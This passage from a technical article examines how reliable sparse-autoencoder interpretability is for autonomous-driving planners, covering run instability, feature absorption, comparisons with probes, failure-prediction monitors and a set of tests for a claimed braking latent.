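The SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The interpretability score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one configuration, the score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so it depends on what the captions describe. In a survey of 16 people, human and automatic scores correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% interval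 from 0.13 to 0.87. The survey covered only two latents, for branches and water.

The TopK dictionaries scored worst in this study, but about 20% of their latents were active, compared with 0.8% for the best-scoring design. The gap in scores may reflect the share of active latents more than the design. Poor captions can also lower a score. The captioner described only textures, shapes and colours in small crops of still pictures, so a latent that tracked slowing perfectly would probably still score low on this version of the test. For driving, it makes more sense to compare latents with measured deceleration than with captions.

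### What another run can change

An SAE starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data can produce a different dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues list this sensitivity to initialisation among the documented weaknesses of SAEs, citing Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The size of the problem varies, since the two OpenVLA dictionaries that Ahmed and colleagues compared shared most of their named latents. A braking latent that appears in one run out of five may be useful for that dictionary, but it is weak evidence that the planner itself has a braking feature.

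Changing the size of the dictionary causes more systematic differences. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. Combining latents from SAEs of different sizes showed that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that many latents were combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. A latent in a large dictionary may therefore be a compound, such as "braking" plus "wet road", and which compounds a researcher sees depends partly on the number of latents. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for better methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

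Archetypal SAEs are one proposed way to make separate runs learn more similar directions, because they require every direction to be an average of real activations. The GTRS comparison doesn't test this benefit, since it has only one run per setting. It does show a possible drawback, because GTRS drove far worse with the archetypal dictionary than with a TopK dictionary of the same size and sparsity. Even if a feature appears in every run, its label could still be wrong, because a dictionary could memorise the same few junctions each time.

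### Braking at lights, braking behind a van

Feature absorption, in which a specific latent is active in place of a general one, can produce exactly the counts in the first table. Suppose the 125 braking events consist of 50 at traffic lights, 15 behind a van and 60 in other situations, and the dictionary has a separate latent for each group:

| Situation | Braking frames | Covered by the general latent |
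|---|---|---|
| At lights | 2,000 | 0 |
| Behind a van | 600 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The misses behind the 48% recall are then unevenly spread, and an engineer could recover them by combining the three latents, but only after noticing that the other two exist. If the two specific latents make no false alarms, the combination is active in 6,600 frames and covers all 5,000 braking frames, which gives a precision of 76%.

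Dorrell explains why training encourages such gaps. In his analysis of dictionaries with an L1 penalty, no optimal latent is active only when another latent is active. A "braking at lights" latent would break this rule if the general braking latent were active too. As with memorised scenes, one latent for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than two, so the solution with the smaller penalty turns the general latent off at lights. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but a combined latent uses one of the $k$ places instead of two, which creates a similar incentive.

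In a well-known example from language models, one latent in a small dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while larger dictionaries had separate latents for base64 digits, base64 letters and ordinary text encoded in base64. Dorrell argues that such splitting doesn't show that the network lacks the general concept, since the training objective alone can cause it. He also finds that real SAEs meet his optimality conditions on their own training data but increasingly fail them on more distant datasets. A dictionary trained on data from one city may therefore have different gaps in another.

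### Comparison with a labelled probe

If an engineer already knows that the target is braking, a linear probe is the obvious alternative. It can use the whole activation, so it can cover lights, vans and pedestrians together. Picking the best of 400 latents with braking labels requires the same labels but restricts the detector to one latent. In language-model tests by Korznikov and colleagues, allowing five latents instead of one raised the fully trained SAE's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.85, which suggests that single latents often miss part of a concept.

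A probe can be misleading too. It may rely on the car's past motion or on a landmark, such as a church before the stop line, so it needs the same tests on new drives and places. High accuracy also doesn't show that the planner uses the direction the probe found.

Advani and colleagues add a comparison with no access to the network's internals at all. Their monitors had to predict various failures of VAD, from its internal planning vector, from observable information (the car's state, the driving command and the planned path), or from both. The table gives AUROC:

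| Failure | Internal vector | Observable information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal vector predicts failures well, but adding it to the observable information did not clearly improve the predictions. This may be unsurprising for the first two rows, because the planned path is part of the definition of the error. The boundary test is stricter, since none of these monitors receives the map that defines the boundary. The study covers two networks and fairly simple monitors, so the vector might still help with other networks or monitors.

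An engineer can also read planned slowing from the spacing of points along the planned path, so a latent that only repeats this information adds nothing as a detector. To add something, it would have to indicate the reason for slowing or respond to a hazard that the plan doesn't account for.

### When nobody knows which labels to ask for

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an update, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Korznikov and colleagues cite it and AxBench, a language-model benchmark, as evidence that SAEs underperform on practical tasks and that other methods often do better. In AxBench, simple baselines controlled language models better than SAEs did. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputed this. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web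 page, describes that paper as a response to AxBench. The dispute about control continues, but the audits of 2026 have shifted attention to whether the tests themselves can be trusted.

These results count most against an SAE when the target is known in advance. A probe for braking can't show that a planner also slows down for the shadows of bridges unless someone thinks to label shadows. A dictionary can suggest such a label. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that responds to car crashes, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal, without first looking for a "crash" feature. An engineer could look for latents in a driving model that are unusually active during unexplained stops, inspect the scenes that activate them and write down a hypothesis. The engineer could then label new scenes for that hypothesis and train a probe, which may well replace the latent as a monitor.

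This use can work despite considerable instability, since a latent from one run can still lead to a true discovery. But the dictionary must contain the unexpected feature, and the artificial-data results suggest that SAEs miss rare features most often.

### Testing a claimed braking latent

Before testing, the researcher should write down whether "braking" means that the car is slowing now, that it needs to slow, or that its planned path includes slowing. They should also write down the threshold above which the feature counts as active, and the precision and recall they expect. For a planner like GTRS, they also have to specify which candidate path the claim is about.

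| Test | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|
| Shuffle whole braking records between drives and repeat the full search | The original match fails to beat the best match in 95% of the shuffles |
| Measure the latent once on new drives and places, with intervals based on events | Among similar scenes, braking is no more common when the latent is active than when it is zero |
| Compute recall separately at lights, behind vehicles and for pedestrians | Recall is close to zero in a common situation, so the latent isn't a general braking latent |
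| Vary the picture and the ego history separately | A latent for called-for slowing changes no more when a light turns red than when the editor redraws it green; a latent for current slowing ignores a change in deceleration |
| Train SAEs with random parts, and an SAE on an untrained planner | They contain equally good braking latents, so the match isn't evidence of something the planner learned |
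| Retrain the SAE with several seeds and sizes | Most runs have no latent, or small group of latents, with similar activity |
| Compare with a linear probe and with the car's speed and planned path | The latent neither detects braking better nor helps to explain it, so it isn't a useful monitor |
| Raise the latent, and set it to zero where the planner brakes | Braking changes no more than with random directions of the same length, or in the wrong direction |

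Failing each test refutes a different claim. A latent that fails the last test may still detect red lights reliably, and changing a latent that fails the retraining test may still control this particular planner. Failing the test on new drives is more serious, because then the name "braking" isn't supported even as a description of when the latent is active.
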